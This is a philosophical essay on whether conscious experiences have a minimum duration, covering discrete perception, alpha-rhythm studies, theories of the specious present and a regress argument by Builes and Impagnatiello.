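The finding that the window lengthens with processing load fits White's view quite well, because it makes the window look like the time a particular process takes. In a 2022 letter to *Inference*, Herzog and Doerig say the finding shows that the duration of a conscious percept depends on processing load. But the experiments measured how long shifts continue to merge, and in Herzog and Doerig's model this merging happens before there is any percept.

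### Ten moments a second?

Reviewing the 2020 paper for *Inference* in 2022, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen agrees that perception is discrete but thinks that two percepts a second is far too slow and prefers about ten. Viewers lose little information when a film is cut to about ten frames a second, and many illusions in which a later event changes how we perceive an earlier one work over about 100 milliseconds. One is the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object seems to be ahead of a flash that appears right beside it. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences of Discrete Sampling in the Visual System* fits several such illusions with a single length for the perceptual moment, 100 to 150 milliseconds, and assumes that we perceive a moving object only at its final position in each moment.

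VanRullen explains the 450-millisecond merging as an effect on memory. On his account, which is Orwellian, a new conscious percept forms about every 100 milliseconds, but later events can overwrite it during the next half second. He supports this with an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter, by sleight of hand, gave them the other one. Most didn't notice, although they had certainly seen the face they chose.

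The photographs show that people can lose track of something they consciously saw, but the swap happened over seconds, and everyone agrees that people can see and then forget something over that long. Dennett and Kinsbourne dispute whether seeing and then forgetting makes sense over a few hundred milliseconds. Herzog and Doerig admit they can't rule out VanRullen's model, but ask why anyone should call the overwritten stage conscious. It is difficult to think of an experiment that would answer that question.

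VanRullen ties his ten percepts a second to the alpha rhythm, an oscillation of 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest over the back of the head. If the brain merges signals that arrive within one alpha cycle, people with a faster rhythm should be able to separate events that are closer together in time. Researchers can test this by measuring each person's alpha frequency and, for example, the shortest gap at which that person reliably sees two flashes instead of one.

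Samaha and Romei (2024), in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, pooled 27 experiments of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.53. The correlation was in the predicted direction in all 27. A correlation of 0.46 means alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people in temporal acuity.

Many of the experiments reported several correlations, which Samaha and Romei first averaged within each experiment. When they instead counted all 75 separately, the figure fell to 0.31. That calculation gives a lot of weight to a study by Buergers and Noppeney, which contributed 27 of the 75 correlations. They tested 20 people over several days and largely failed to find the link.

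Samaha and Romei each ran some of the pooled experiments, and they did not keep a record of every study they screened. They checked for missing negative results and estimate that it would take more than a hundred unpublished null studies to make the effect negligible. *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception* (2024), a critical review in the same issue of the journal, calls the evidence contentious and the mechanism unclear. The correlation is probably real, but its size is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

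Correlations between people also don't show that the alpha rhythm sets the length of the windows. A better test would be to speed up or slow down a person's alpha and see whether their windows shrink or stretch. Samaha and Romei describe a 2015 experiment, which Romei co-authored, on an illusion in which two beeps make one flash look like two. Weak electrical currents alternating slightly slower than a person's own rhythm widened the window for the illusion, and faster ones narrowed it.

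Rhythmic lights and sounds have given less consistent results. In *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*, Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018) presented rhythms 2 cycles a second faster or slower than each person's own alpha rhythm. Accuracy fluctuated more quickly after the faster rhythm. But in one experiment in *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception*, the faster rhythm seemed, if anything, to make people worse at telling two flashes apart.

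Even a solid link wouldn't show that alpha divides experience into moments. The rhythm might only make the visual cortex alternately more and less excitable, so that stimuli look stronger at some points in the cycle than at others. *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses* describes both possibilities and finds that current evidence doesn't clearly favour either. White points out that the phase of the rhythm explains only about 10 to 20% of the variability in perception. He thinks the rhythm never shuts information out completely, and only lets in somewhat less at some times than at others.

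More recent work, such as *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, extends the link to how precisely people judge durations. These findings also concern the precision of processing and do not establish how long experiences last.

### Can an unchanging state be an experience of movement?

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2018), in *In the interest of saving time*, reject discrete perception, partly because they think neurons respond too slowly for it. They used recordings from the visual cortex of an awake monkey to predict how the cortex would respond to a signal that switches abruptly between two levels. At 2 switches a second, the predicted response changed in clear steps. At 20 a second, which they think is a plausible rate for the experience of movement, it was a smooth curve.

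This counts against theories that we see movement as a rapid series of still frames. It counts little against the two-stage model, in which two or three updates a second are enough because each percept already contains the movement.

Their point about everyday experience is harder to answer. Someone in a café hears a conversation, watches people pass and feels the warmth of a cup, and these things begin and end at different times. If each updated in its own steps, the steps would overlap so much that the total would hardly differ from a continuous stream. White similarly thinks that the products of different processes each enter consciousness when they are ready. The laboratory evidence for separate windows comes mostly from single streams of simple stimuli on an otherwise empty screen, so it doesn't show whether all of experience ever updates at once.

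Fekete and colleagues also argue that the two-stage model can't account for seeing something move. In the colour phi illusion, people seem to experience the disk in one place and then in another. If one unchanging brain state underlies the whole episode, either people don't experience movement, or their experience changes while the brain state doesn't. The second possibility would violate supervenience, the principle that experience can't differ without a physical difference.

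Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that simple sliding windows can't explain apparent motion either, and that the supervenience argument works only against qualia realists, who believe, roughly, that experiences have felt qualities in their own right. Doerig and colleagues don't consider themselves qualia realists. The second reply won't help most people who wonder how brief a pleasure can be, since they are usually asking about felt qualities.

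A qualia realist can also answer Fekete and colleagues with Lee's point that experiences may not share the structure of the events they present. If a single unchanging experience can present a disk as moving, then the experience doesn't change while the brain stays the same, and supervenience is not violated. To block this answer, Fekete and colleagues would need to show that experiencing movement requires a changing experience. Miller's principle implies this, since on his view seeing a disk cross the screen in a third of a second must take a third of a second.

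## Does the experienced present set a minimum length for experience?

Someone plays a C on a piano and, half a second later, a D. The listener hears the D follow the C, which is more than hearing a D and remembering a C the way one remembers that the phone rang this morning. The two notes seem to belong to one stretch of time that is going on now, although the C stopped before the D began.

William James called the experienced present the "specious present" in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), taking the term from E. R. Clay. Clay chose the word "specious" because he thought this stretch of time is really part of the recent past and only seems present. He gave the example of a bar of a song, whose notes all seem to the listener to be in the present. James added that people feel the interval as a whole, with its two ends inside it, rather than feeling one end, then the other, and inferring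 that time passed between them.

If the present we experience always has some breadth, that breadth might set a minimum length for experience, but only on two further assumptions. Every experience would have to present a stretch of time, feeling pleasure as much as hearing two notes, and an experience would have to last as long as the stretch it presents. Even then, the usual measurements of the specious present wouldn't give us the minimum, because they aim to find the longest stretch anyone can take in as a whole, not the shortest.

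### Three models of hearing one note follow another

Philosophers disagree about what happens in a listener when the note D follows the note C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers into cinematic, retentional and extensional models.

On the cinematic model, experience is a rapid series of static snapshots with little or no duration. A listener has snapshots of the note C, then snapshots of the note D, but strictly speaking never hears one follow the other. Thomas Reid held a similar view in 1785 and thought that memory supplies the succession. Philippe Chuard, who defends the model today, adds that we fail to notice small gaps and jumps between snapshots, which helps to explain why we seem to hear succession. If he is right, the experienced present sets no minimum length for experience, since nothing in a snapshot of a C needs time to unfold. Any minimum would have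 to come from the underlying brain process.

Barry Dainton, a critic of the model, imagines five people beside a tennis match with their eyes closed. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. There are five experiences in succession, but nobody sees the ball move. Chuard can answer that one person's snapshots, unlike those of the five people, come with memories of the earlier ones. Dainton thinks memories are too faint to explain how we perceive change, and that does seem to be a problem, because the C doesn't sound like something recalled.

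A newer version of the model uses the waterfall illusion. After you stare at a waterfall, the bank beside it seems to move upwards without getting any higher. Perhaps the brain has a separate signal for motion, which a single snapshot could carry. This might work for sight, but critics point out that we have no reason so far to think that hearing, touch and thought each have such a signal.

Edmund Husserl developed the best-known version of the retentional model in the early twentieth century. When the D sounds, the listener has a "primal impression" of the D, a "retention" of the C as just past, and a "protention", which is often only a vague openness to what comes next. All three exist at the same moment. Husserl distinguished retention from ordinary memory because the listener is still aware of the C and doesn't have to recall it.

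A retentional experience could therefore be momentary and still present a half-second stretch. Many recent defenders explain this by treating experiences as representations, much as Herzog and colleagues do with their duration labels.

Ian Phillips raises a complication in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*. Many contemporary retentionalists think someone could have a retention of the note C without ever having experienced the C, but Husserl denied this. If Husserl is right, a momentary experience of a D following a C can occur only at the end of a longer period of experience, so a mind that existed for only an instant couldn't have one, however good its representations were.

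C. D. Broad's theory, from *Scientific Thought* (1923), falls between the retentional and extensional models. Broad thought that each act of awareness is momentary but reaches across a short interval, so that one act takes in both the C and the D at the times when they occur. It isn't obvious how long an experience lasts on this view, because the act has no duration, but the act together with what it takes in lasts as long as the interval. The theory also has trouble with brief events. If a click sounds during the D, a great many neighbouring acts will each take it in, so the listener should hear it repeatedly or for much longer than it lasts, but listeners don't.

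In 1897, William Stern rejected the assumption behind retentionalism, calling it a "dogma" that we can experience things together only if they are in the mind at the same time. On the extensional model, which he helped to found, the experience of the D following the C is itself spread out in time. It starts with hearing the C and ends with hearing the D, and the two form one experience although they are never simultaneous. Of the three models, only this one makes an experience last as long as the stretch of time it presents.

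The extensional model is therefore probably the best place to start looking for a minimum length, but it doesn't immediately provide one. If hearing the C is itself an experience, it is shorter than the experience of hearing both notes, and half of it might be an even shorter experience. Bertrand Russell's 1915 version of the model relies on such parts. He suggested that when an E follows the D, the experiences of C-then-D and D-then-E share a single hearing of the D, which is why we don't hear the D twice.

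An extensionalist can get a minimum only by holding that a whole experience is more fundamental than its parts. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, holds something like this view, on which extended stretches of experience are fundamental and instants are not. Matthew Soteriou similarly thinks that what someone experiences at an instant depends on what they experience over an interval around it. On such a view, the hearing of the C may exist only as part of a longer experience, as a bend exists only as part of a road. A basic experience would then have to last for some length of time.

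Even this does not fix how many seconds the stretch lasts. Phillips claims that experiences match the events they present in order, simultaneity and relative duration. If every process in the listener's brain ran a thousand times faster, the listener would still hear the C before the D, and hearing each note would take up the same share of the whole experience. Miller's stricter principle, which requires an experience to last as long as the events it presents, would no longer hold.

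### Lee's atoms

Geoffrey Lee defends a fourth possibility in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014). He agrees with the retentionalists that an experience can present a stretch of time longer than the experience itself lasts. But he thinks that experiences are neural processes, which always take time, so no experience is instantaneous. He calls experiences "atomic" because, although they take time, they have no shorter experiences as parts.

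Suppose, for illustration, that 100 milliseconds of brain activity realize the experience of a D following a C. On Lee's view, the first 50 milliseconds of that activity are half of a process that realizes one experience, and are not themselves an experience of the C. If the process stopped there, the experience of the D following the C would not have occurred. An extensionalist could agree with Lee that the experience lasts 100 milliseconds, but would say that its first half is an experience of the C.

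Lee's atoms come close to the basic experiences for which Builes and Impagnatiello state their minimum, since nobody has an atom by having shorter experiences. On Lee's view, the minimum depends on how long the process that realizes the experience takes, not on how long the presented stretch of time seems, so it is a question for neuroscience. His claim that every atom takes some time leaves open whether there is one fixed length that all atoms must reach.

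One of Lee's main arguments is about how the brain uses information. When the D arrives, the listener can tell that it is higher than the C and came later, so the brain must still have a trace of the C and combine it with the signal from the D. Cognitive psychologists widely assume that information about the recent past can influence what we think and do only if it is present all at once in some later state. A state that contains both notes and their order already seems to have everything needed to present the succession, so it is hard to see what would be gained if the experience also unfolded note by note.

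The argument is good if brains work only this way, which is disputed. Gerardo Viera, in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* (2019), argues that it doesn't establish Lee's view. Some models of how the brain times events under a second long have no clock and no stored number. In these models, a changing pattern of activity carries the information, just as the spread of ripples on a lake shows how long ago a pebble fell in. Viera thinks experiences based on such processes would be extended in the way extensionalists believe.

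Viera doesn't think the extensional model fits every case either. If experimenters add a short delay between a button press and a flash, people come to perceive the two as closer together than they are, and sometimes in reverse order. He concludes that neither theory is true of all temporal experience. An extensionalist could admit that experience doesn't match events at very short intervals, but those are the intervals that matter for setting a minimum length.

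Introspection seems to give the extensional model little support. Hearing the two notes does seem to take as long as the notes do, and Phillips argues that experience can't systematically seem to have a temporal structure it lacks. Viera replies with an example in which Susan has to keep track of two events she can't observe. One device sounds a tone for each event, in the right order and with the right gap. Another shows two coloured lights, one for which event came first and one for how long the gap was. Susan learns the same facts from either device. If experiences get their content from the information they carry, then the information an experience carries about the notes doesn't show whether it is structured like the tones or like the lights. Viera's reply seems right, though it doesn't show that the extensional model is false.

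### Estimates from a hundredth of a second to twelve seconds

James thought the clearest part of the specious present covered about the last dozen seconds, with a vaguer fringe reaching back up to a minute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* traces the dozen seconds to an experiment by Dietze, who measured the longest rapid series of sounds that people could recall accurately. That experiment tested memory, so it may not show how long a sound is heard as present. A simple check is to clap three times, one second apart, and ask whether you are still hearing the first clap when the third one comes. Most people will probably say they aren't, which suggests that James's figure is too long and that two seconds may be too long as well.

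The psychologist Ernst Pöppel puts the subjective present at two to three seconds, and says that many different experiments converge on this figure. People can reproduce the length of a sound or a light very accurately up to about that limit. They hear identical metronome clicks in groups, with some clicks sounding stressed, and the groups last no longer than about 2.5 seconds. A drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit switches between the two roughly every three seconds.

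White (2017), who also doubts that the moving-line windows are windows of consciousness, reviewed this evidence in *The three-second "subjective present"* and found that most of it doesn't support a three-second unit. In the experiments on reproducing durations, proponents of Pöppel's view had fitted one straight line to intervals below three seconds and another to those above. White saw no break at three seconds. The tendency to underestimate grew as the intervals got longer, and a single curve might fit just as well.

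Some results do favour Pöppel. Woodrow (1930) asked people to reproduce intervals from a fifth of a second to 30 seconds, and told them not to count. Their reproductions varied by 8 to 10% for intervals up to two seconds, and by 16 or 17% for longer ones, which participants said felt like guesswork. In a 2007 experiment, participants did another mental task while they reproduced intervals of one to five seconds. Those with better working memory did better on several of the intervals of three seconds or more, but not on the shorter ones, as one would expect if the brain times short intervals automatically.

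Other experiments with a second task did not find the change. In one, extra mental load had about the same effect on all durations from 1.85 to 6.45 seconds, and in another the effect was similar at two and five seconds. The way people time intervals may change at around two or three seconds, but even if it does, the link to the experienced present is weak, because reproducing a two-second interval accurately doesn't mean that one experienced its beginning and end together.

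White also objects that the hypothesis is hard to test. Marc Wittmann and a co-author allow the experienced moment to last from 300 milliseconds to three seconds, so almost any grouping in that range would support the hypothesis. White thinks that the brain combines information over many different spans, that none of them is special, and that the span depends more on how much is happening than on how much time has passed.

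Shorter estimates rest on less evidence. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Vittorio Benussi estimated about 750 milliseconds from experiments with very brief displays, which were meant to measure the longest change people can take in as a whole. Philosophers also cited the same figure as an established result, but J. D. Mabbott pointed out in 1951 that it seemed to come largely from experiments in the 1880s on a different question, namely which intervals people judge most accurately, and that later attempts to replicate those experiments had failed. Among philosophers, Michael Lockwood suggests a second to a second and a half, Dainton tentatively suggests half a second or less, and Galen Strawson suggests about 300 milliseconds.

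White (2020), in *The perceived present*, gives an even lower figure. He proposes that the brain marks each new product of perception as "present" and holds it for at most about 100 milliseconds, because information kept much longer would be out of date. These products arrive from about 130 milliseconds to half a second or more after the stimulus, and the shared marker makes them all seem to be happening now. White says he isn't offering a theory of consciousness, so his figure is how long the brain holds a product of perception, which may or may not be how long an experience lasts.

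Pockett, who argued against Libet for a short latency, doubts that the experienced present has a single length. In *How long is "now"?* (2003), Pockett concludes from people's sense of time passing under different conditions that "now" normally lasts from about 10 milliseconds to several seconds, and in extreme cases several hours. This range is so wide that people are probably using the word for more than one thing.

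None of these estimates is a minimum length for experience, and the longer ones would be very implausible minimums. A patient might come round from an anaesthetic for half a second, in severe pain, and then go under again. If experiences had to last three seconds, the patient would have felt nothing, and the metronome clicks and the duck-rabbit give us no reason to believe that.

### Is consciousness science looking at too short a scale?

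Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, think researchers have made the opposite mistake and looked for consciousness in periods too short to contain it. They draw on Georg Northoff and Victor Lamme's review of eight theories of consciousness. Several leading theories deal only with processes between about 100 and 300 milliseconds. Integrated information theory, for instance, puts a single experience at about 100 milliseconds. Kent and Wittmann think this is because researchers show people masked or ambiguous stimuli and look for the brain's response in the next few hundred milliseconds, so their theories end up describing that period.

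Kent and Wittmann call these short periods "functional moments" and hold that they are not conscious. On their account, the brain joins them into conscious "experienced moments" that last up to a few seconds. Someone who hears the opening of "Hey Jude" hears two separate words and also one phrase, and a theory that covers only the time of the first word can't explain hearing the phrase. Kent and Wittmann recommend experiments with no stimulus, in which people wait and then report how the time passed.

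If all of this is right, the minimum for an experience would be much longer than the tens of milliseconds suggested by the masking experiments. But most of their argument concerns the experience of time, the feeling that it passes and that one thing leads to another. This plausibly takes longer than 100 milliseconds, and the theories they criticise probably do neglect it. It sets a minimum for every experience only if all experience includes a sense of time passing. They take that claim from James and Husserl, whose evidence was mostly careful attention to their own adult human experience.

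Kent and Wittmann also warn against assuming that an experience lasts as long as a period over which the brain combines information. This warning applies to their own evidence from grouped beats and ambiguous figures, the evidence White doubts most. They acknowledge that whether a fairly fixed present exists is "by no means a settled question".

### Does a pleasure have to present any succession?

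To hear a melody, we have to experience its notes as following one another, but a pleasure may not have to include any succession. Someone in a warm bath may feel a steady glow in which nothing seems to come before anything else, and it isn't clear why the glow would need earlier and later parts to feel good.

David Hume gives some support to this thought. He held that we get the idea of time only from things that succeed one another, never from an unchanging object. If the glow were the only thing in someone's mind and never changed, then on Hume's view it would present no time, and the specious present would set no minimum length for it. *The Whence and Whither of Experience* describes a similar thought about a toothache or an intense pleasure, which we naturally think of as wholly present throughout the time it lasts. But physical processes have different parts at different times, so anyone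 who thinks a pleasure is a physical process has to give up this natural picture or explain it away.

James came to the opposite view from Hume's, writing in 1909 that even the tiniest feeling we can have comes "with an earlier and a later part". Brian O'Shaughnessy argues that an experience is in flux even when nothing in it changes, because it is constantly renewed. His claim is about how an experience exists, and an experience could be constantly renewed without presenting anything as earlier or later. So only James's claim implies that every pleasure has a specious present. Even James's claim sets a minimum length only if we add an extensional account on which the shorter parts can't exist by themselves. On Lee's view, a very short process might still realize a feeling that seems to have a beginning and an end.

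Brain damage offers some evidence about which parts of temporal experience people can do without. The patient L.M., who had damage to an area of the visual cortex that specialises in motion, said that tea being poured looked frozen, like a glacier, and that people were suddenly here or there without her seeing them move. She could still recognise a car. So seeing does not require seeing motion, at least in a person who can still tell from her other senses and memory that time is passing.

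However, nobody seems to have lost the experience of time altogether. McKenna (2021) remarks that people never go "timeless" in the way they go blind, and infers that temporality belongs to whatever produces consciousness in general. Viera's explanation is instead that the brain has many separate timing mechanisms, so damage to one leaves the others working. The frontal cortex, for example, seems to matter for timing in seconds and the cerebellum for timing in milliseconds. If he is right, there are no timeless patients because it is hard to knock out every mechanism at once, and we still don't know whether someone who lost them all could feel pleasure.

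Deep meditation may seem to provide the examples of experience without succession that brain damage doesn't. Some experienced meditators describe states in which awareness continues after thoughts, images and bodily sensations have stopped, which could naturally be called "pure duration". If they are right, there can be an experience in which nothing follows anything else, and a bare pleasure might well be another such experience.

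There are reasons to be careful with meditators' reports of "pure duration". Henri Bergson used the phrase for almost the reverse of what the meditators mean, a continuous flow in which each state melts into the next. Even in the meditators' sense, a state that seems to go on is not obviously timeless. McKenna similarly argues that in the waterfall illusion, the bank must at least seem to persist in order to seem to flow.

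Meditators also describe the state afterwards, from memory. They may have had a few faint thoughts and forgotten them, just as some of the masked digits may have been experienced and forgotten. People who have trained for years in a tradition that describes such states also know what they are supposed to find. It is also unclear how anyone could notice during the state that nothing was changing, because the noticing would itself be a change.

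The reports may be accurate despite these doubts. But even an accurate report would describe a state that lasted for some time in a mature human brain. It could show that an experience needn't present any succession, but not whether the same state could have lasted only a millisecond.

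## Must there be a minimum at all?

A state in which nothing follows anything else could perhaps last a millisecond, or no time at all. Most philosophers who have considered whether such a state could take no time reject the idea. Builes and Impagnatiello set out the reasons for rejecting it, which support Minimal Positive Duration, the view that your basic experiences all last at least some fixed length of time L. They then argue against that view.

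A weaker thesis, Positive Duration, is that every experience takes some time. If only this thesis is true, there could be experiences of a millisecond, a microsecond, a nanosecond and so on, with no shortest one.

One reason to believe in a minimum is that people seem to experience change itself, and many philosophers think an experience of change must be spread out in time, as the change is. But this assumes something like the extensional model, which retentionalists reject.

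It is very hard to conceive of a pain with no duration, such as the agony of a person who exists for only a single instant. Galen Strawson takes it for granted that experience takes time, and many others find it obvious. Nick Treanor tries to argue for this in *The Whence and Whither of Experience*. He imagines that what you hear switches every trillionth of a second between a foghorn and the equally loud, steady tone of a flatlining heart monitor. You surely wouldn't notice the switching. Neither sound should drown out the other, you never hear a blend, and you can't be hearing nothing, so Treanor concludes that no such experience is possible.

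But these answers are all about what you would notice, and noticing takes people far longer than a trillionth of a second. Treanor also thinks the minimum applies to what experience presents, because experience doesn't represent the world in such fine detail. If so, we can't infer anything from the foghorn about how long the experience itself takes.

The best reason to think there is a minimum is that neurons cannot fire in an instant. If an experience lasts at least as long as the brain activity that realizes it, then the experience takes time too. Builes and Impagnatiello derive this condition from Phenomenal Internalism, the principle that two people who are physically exactly alike throughout a period have the same experiences during that period. Suppose the brain activity that realizes your experience began before the experience did. Someone could then match you exactly for as long as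 the experience lasted but lack the earlier activity, and so lack the experience, which contradicts the principle.

This shows only that experiences take some time. To get a minimum, we also have to assume that the relevant brain processes have a shortest possible duration. That is hard to deny, because none of them takes less than half the Planck time of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

### The first fifty milliseconds of a pleasure

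Suppose the minimum is 100 milliseconds and someone feels a steady pleasure for one second. *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration* divides the second into twenty periods of 50 milliseconds and asks whether the person feels pleasure during the first. If someone had knocked them out at the end of that period, they would have felt no pleasure, because the brain activity would have been too short.

Richard Chappell, who devised the case, is inclined to say that the person does feel pleasure in the first 50 milliseconds. But then what they feel during that period depends on what happens afterwards. If the future is open, there may be no fact at the time about whether they are feeling pleasure, and the next 50 milliseconds settle it retroactively, which Chappell finds weird.

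We could say instead that the person feels pleasure over the whole second but not in any of the twenty periods. A commenter on Chappell's post saw nothing strange in this, since wholes often have properties that their parts lack. Chappell replied that if you have a constant, uninterrupted experience over a period, you should be having it at each moment.

Whether there must be a minimum depends on what kind of thing an experience is. Someone who sits in a chair for an hour is sitting at every instant of the hour. But as Treanor points out, someone who runs for an hour isn't running at any single nanosecond, because running takes more than can happen in that time. A nanosecond contains only part of a run. If pleasure is a process, it should be like running. Aristotle instead contrasted pleasure with walking, because he thought a pleasure is complete at any moment. Treanor thinks we mistake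 the steadiness of what we feel for a property of the feeling itself. An experience can present warmth as filling a whole second without itself being present at every instant of that second.

The comparison with running is a good defence of the second answer, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the future. The first 50 milliseconds still fall within a period of pleasure only if the activity continues.

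Chappell's third answer, the dualist's delayed pleasure, does remove the dependence of present experience on later events. If the pleasure starts and ends 100 milliseconds after the brain activity that causes it, what the person feels at 120 milliseconds depends only on what has already happened. But if they die at 1,000 milliseconds, the pleasure still has 100 milliseconds left to run. Chappell suggests that the subject might outlive the brain for that long.

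This defense of a minimum may establish one only for the activity that causes an experience, not for the experience itself. Suppose that pleasure at any moment requires the right activity throughout the preceding 100 milliseconds. Then 101 milliseconds of activity would produce about one millisecond of pleasure.

### The proof that nobody's consciousness could have begun

Builes and Impagnatiello turn the same difficulty into a proof. In their thought experiment, you are in a closed room looking at a bright red wall, and an exact duplicate of you is in an identical room looking at an identical wall. Nothing unusual happens in either room up to and including noon. Directly after noon, a bomb destroys your duplicate. The question is whether your duplicate was conscious at noon.

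They think the duplicate was clearly conscious at noon, because you were, and nothing had happened to the duplicate by then that hadn't happened to you. To strengthen the argument, they suppose that a quantum event with a chance of one half decides whether the bomb goes off. If the duplicate's consciousness at noon depends on the bomb not going off, then at noon there is a 50% chance that the duplicate is conscious. They don't think present consciousness can be a matter of chance in this way.

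The case supports a premise they call Not Wholly Future Dependent. If you are conscious at a time, at least one of the experiences that make you conscious then must not extend past that time, though others may. Suppose one experience runs from 0 to 100 milliseconds and another from 50 to 150. At 100 milliseconds you are conscious because of both, and the first would still make you conscious then if a bomb cut off the second.

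With a minimum of 100 milliseconds, the proof goes like this:

1. You are conscious at noon.
2. By the premise about the future, some basic experience that makes you conscious at noon does not extend past noon.
3. By Minimal Positive Duration, that experience lasts at least 100 milliseconds, so it had begun by 100 milliseconds before noon.
4. You were therefore conscious 100 milliseconds before noon.
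5. The same reasoning applies at that earlier time, so you were conscious 200 milliseconds before noon, then 300, and so on without end.

For a forty-year-old, about 13 billion steps lead back to birth, and roughly another quarter of a billion to conception. The steps continue past conception, and past the Big Bang. Since nobody has been conscious forever, at least one premise must be false.

The proof needs both assumptions, that experiences have a minimum duration and that being conscious at a given moment can't depend on the future. If every experience takes time but there is no shortest one, your first moments could contain arbitrarily brief experiences, and the proof's steps back in time could shrink so that they never reach past the beginning of your consciousness. If there is a minimum but consciousness can depend on the future, your first experience could run from the moment you became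 conscious to 100 milliseconds later. You would be conscious at its first moment because of an experience that was mostly still to come.

No moment comes directly after noon, because there is always another moment between noon and any later one. Builes and Impagnatiello therefore give a version in which the bomb explodes half of L after noon, here 50 milliseconds. Each step then goes back 50 milliseconds, and you still end up with an endless past.

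### Is it just the paradox of the heap?

A sorites paradox leads by small steps from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood. Taking one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap, but if you repeat this often enough, you have to call a single grain a heap. Most philosophers blame the vagueness of "heap", and perhaps "conscious" is vague in the same way.

Builes and Impagnatiello reply that consciousness isn't vague. If it is a fundamental feature of the world, as dualists and panpsychists believe, any vagueness would have to be in the world itself and not just in our words. Many physicalists also find a borderline case of consciousness hard to make sense of. Builes and Impagnatiello borrow Jonathan Simon's comparison between being conscious and a light being on. A light can be very dim, but if it gives any light at all, it is on.

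Their other reply is that vagueness about L doesn't matter. Suppose 60 milliseconds of the right activity is definitely too short for an experience, 140 is definitely long enough, and there is no fact of the matter in between. The proof can use 60 as its L, since every definite experience lasts at least that long. If even 60 is in doubt, it can use half the Planck time. The steps are then extremely small, but enough of them will still go back as far as you like.

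Someone who believes in a minimum duration can easily admit that it is blurry, so blurriness alone is not a good objection. Running, for example, has no exact minimum duration, but it certainly takes longer than a nanosecond. Neuroscientists state their theories in terms with blurred edges, such as "representation" and even "neuron", so a threshold stated in those terms would probably be blurry too.

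The harder problem is whether a borderline experience makes sense. In a borderline case, there would be no fact about whether anyone felt anything. A faint pain doesn't qualify, because someone definitely feels it. Most people probably can't imagine a borderline case, but they can't imagine a pain with no duration either, and Builes and Impagnatiello ask us not to treat our failure to imagine such a pain as decisive.

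### Letting the future settle it

Someone who wants to keep a minimum duration can reject the premise about the future. Builes and Impagnatiello say the views of Phillips and Soteriou are in tension with that premise. Phillips takes stretches of experience to be more fundamental than instants, and puts their length at about half a second. On his view, a batsman watching a ball cross the pitch can be experiencing its motion at an instant, but only because that instant is part of a longer experience of the motion.

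Phillips uses this idea to explain an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit. Experimenters deliver five very brief taps at the wrist, then five taps 10 centimetres up the arm, then five taps 20 centimetres up. The taps are usually about 50 milliseconds apart. People feel them hop up the arm at roughly even intervals, so most of the wrist taps seem to land further up. If the experimenters stop after the first five, people feel them all at the wrist. This raises the question of where someone feels the second tap just after it lands. Perhaps they feel it at the wrist and immediately forget, or perhaps the brain waits for the later taps before they feel anything. Phillips says the question has no answer until we know what the person experiences over the next few hundred milliseconds.

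Builes and Impagnatiello reject this sort of dependence, and the rabbit illusion doesn't prove that it exists. A delay of 240 milliseconds or more would explain the illusion just as well, as Phillips acknowledges, and Libet's critics have not shown that every experience arrives sooner than that. But Phillips does give a coherent account of how the future could matter without anything travelling backwards in time. On this account, the later taps determine which longer experience the earlier moment belongs to, without changing what happened at the wrist.

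On this kind of view, your duplicate might still be conscious at noon. Noon would be the last moment of the duplicate's stretch of seeing red, but for you it would fall in the middle of a different stretch. Builes and Impagnatiello object that the two of you would then have had different basic experiences before noon purely because of what happened after it, and that this violates Phenomenal Internalism, since you were physically identical up to noon. Both objections are correct, but Phillips's explanation of the rabbit already commits him to differences of this kind.

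Someone who believes in a minimum may not have to go nearly as far as Phillips. Suppose every basic experience lasts exactly 100 milliseconds, and they overlap so densely that one is ending at every moment. Someone wakes from dreamless sleep at seven o'clock. At ten past seven, an experience has just finished, so whether they are conscious at that moment doesn't depend on what comes next. Whether they are conscious depends wholly on the future only during the first 100 milliseconds after seven. Your duplicate had been looking at the wall for some time, so they would be conscious at noon after all.

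A bomb that killed the sleeper 50 milliseconds after seven would have killed someone who never woke up. This is much less startling than the result about noon, because it is more or less what it means to say that experience has a minimum. Builes and Impagnatiello would answer that the first moment of consciousness is as present as any other, so if present consciousness can't depend on the future at noon, it can't at seven either. But the premise looks obvious in the Two Rooms case because the person described has already been conscious for a while, and the proof requires the premise to hold at the first moment of consciousness.

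The reply is weaker if experiences follow one another without overlapping, as separate percepts would. The beginning of every experience would then depend on its end. If the bomb went off 50 milliseconds into your duplicate's new percept, your duplicate would have last been conscious when the previous percept ended.

### Running, digestion and fame

Making present consciousness depend on the future is a bigger problem on some views of consciousness than on others. Builes and Impagnatiello give the example of a plane that is five minutes from take-off. Whether it is depends on what happens in the next five minutes, and nobody objects to that. They contrast this with mass and electric charge, which a particle has at a given moment whatever happens to it later. They think that if consciousness is fundamental, it should be like charge.

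If consciousness is a higher-level biological process, like digestion, then whether it is occurring at a given moment should depend partly on what happens next, as it does with running. Suppose someone starting a sprint pushes off and is vaporised halfway through the first stride. It is reasonable to say that they never ran, though the same half-stride would have been the beginning of a run if they had carried on. We could construct a proof that every runner has been running forever, but nobody would accept it, because it assumes that whether someone is running now cannot depend on the future.

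Vagueness makes this less puzzling, because we don't expect a run to have an exact first moment. But the comparison with running matters more, because even a process with exact boundaries can have a beginning that counts as part of it only if the rest follows. Builes and Impagnatiello say the best way to defend Minimal Positive Duration is to treat consciousness as vague and reducible, like photosynthesis. That seems right, and many neuroscientists would happily accept that view of consciousness.

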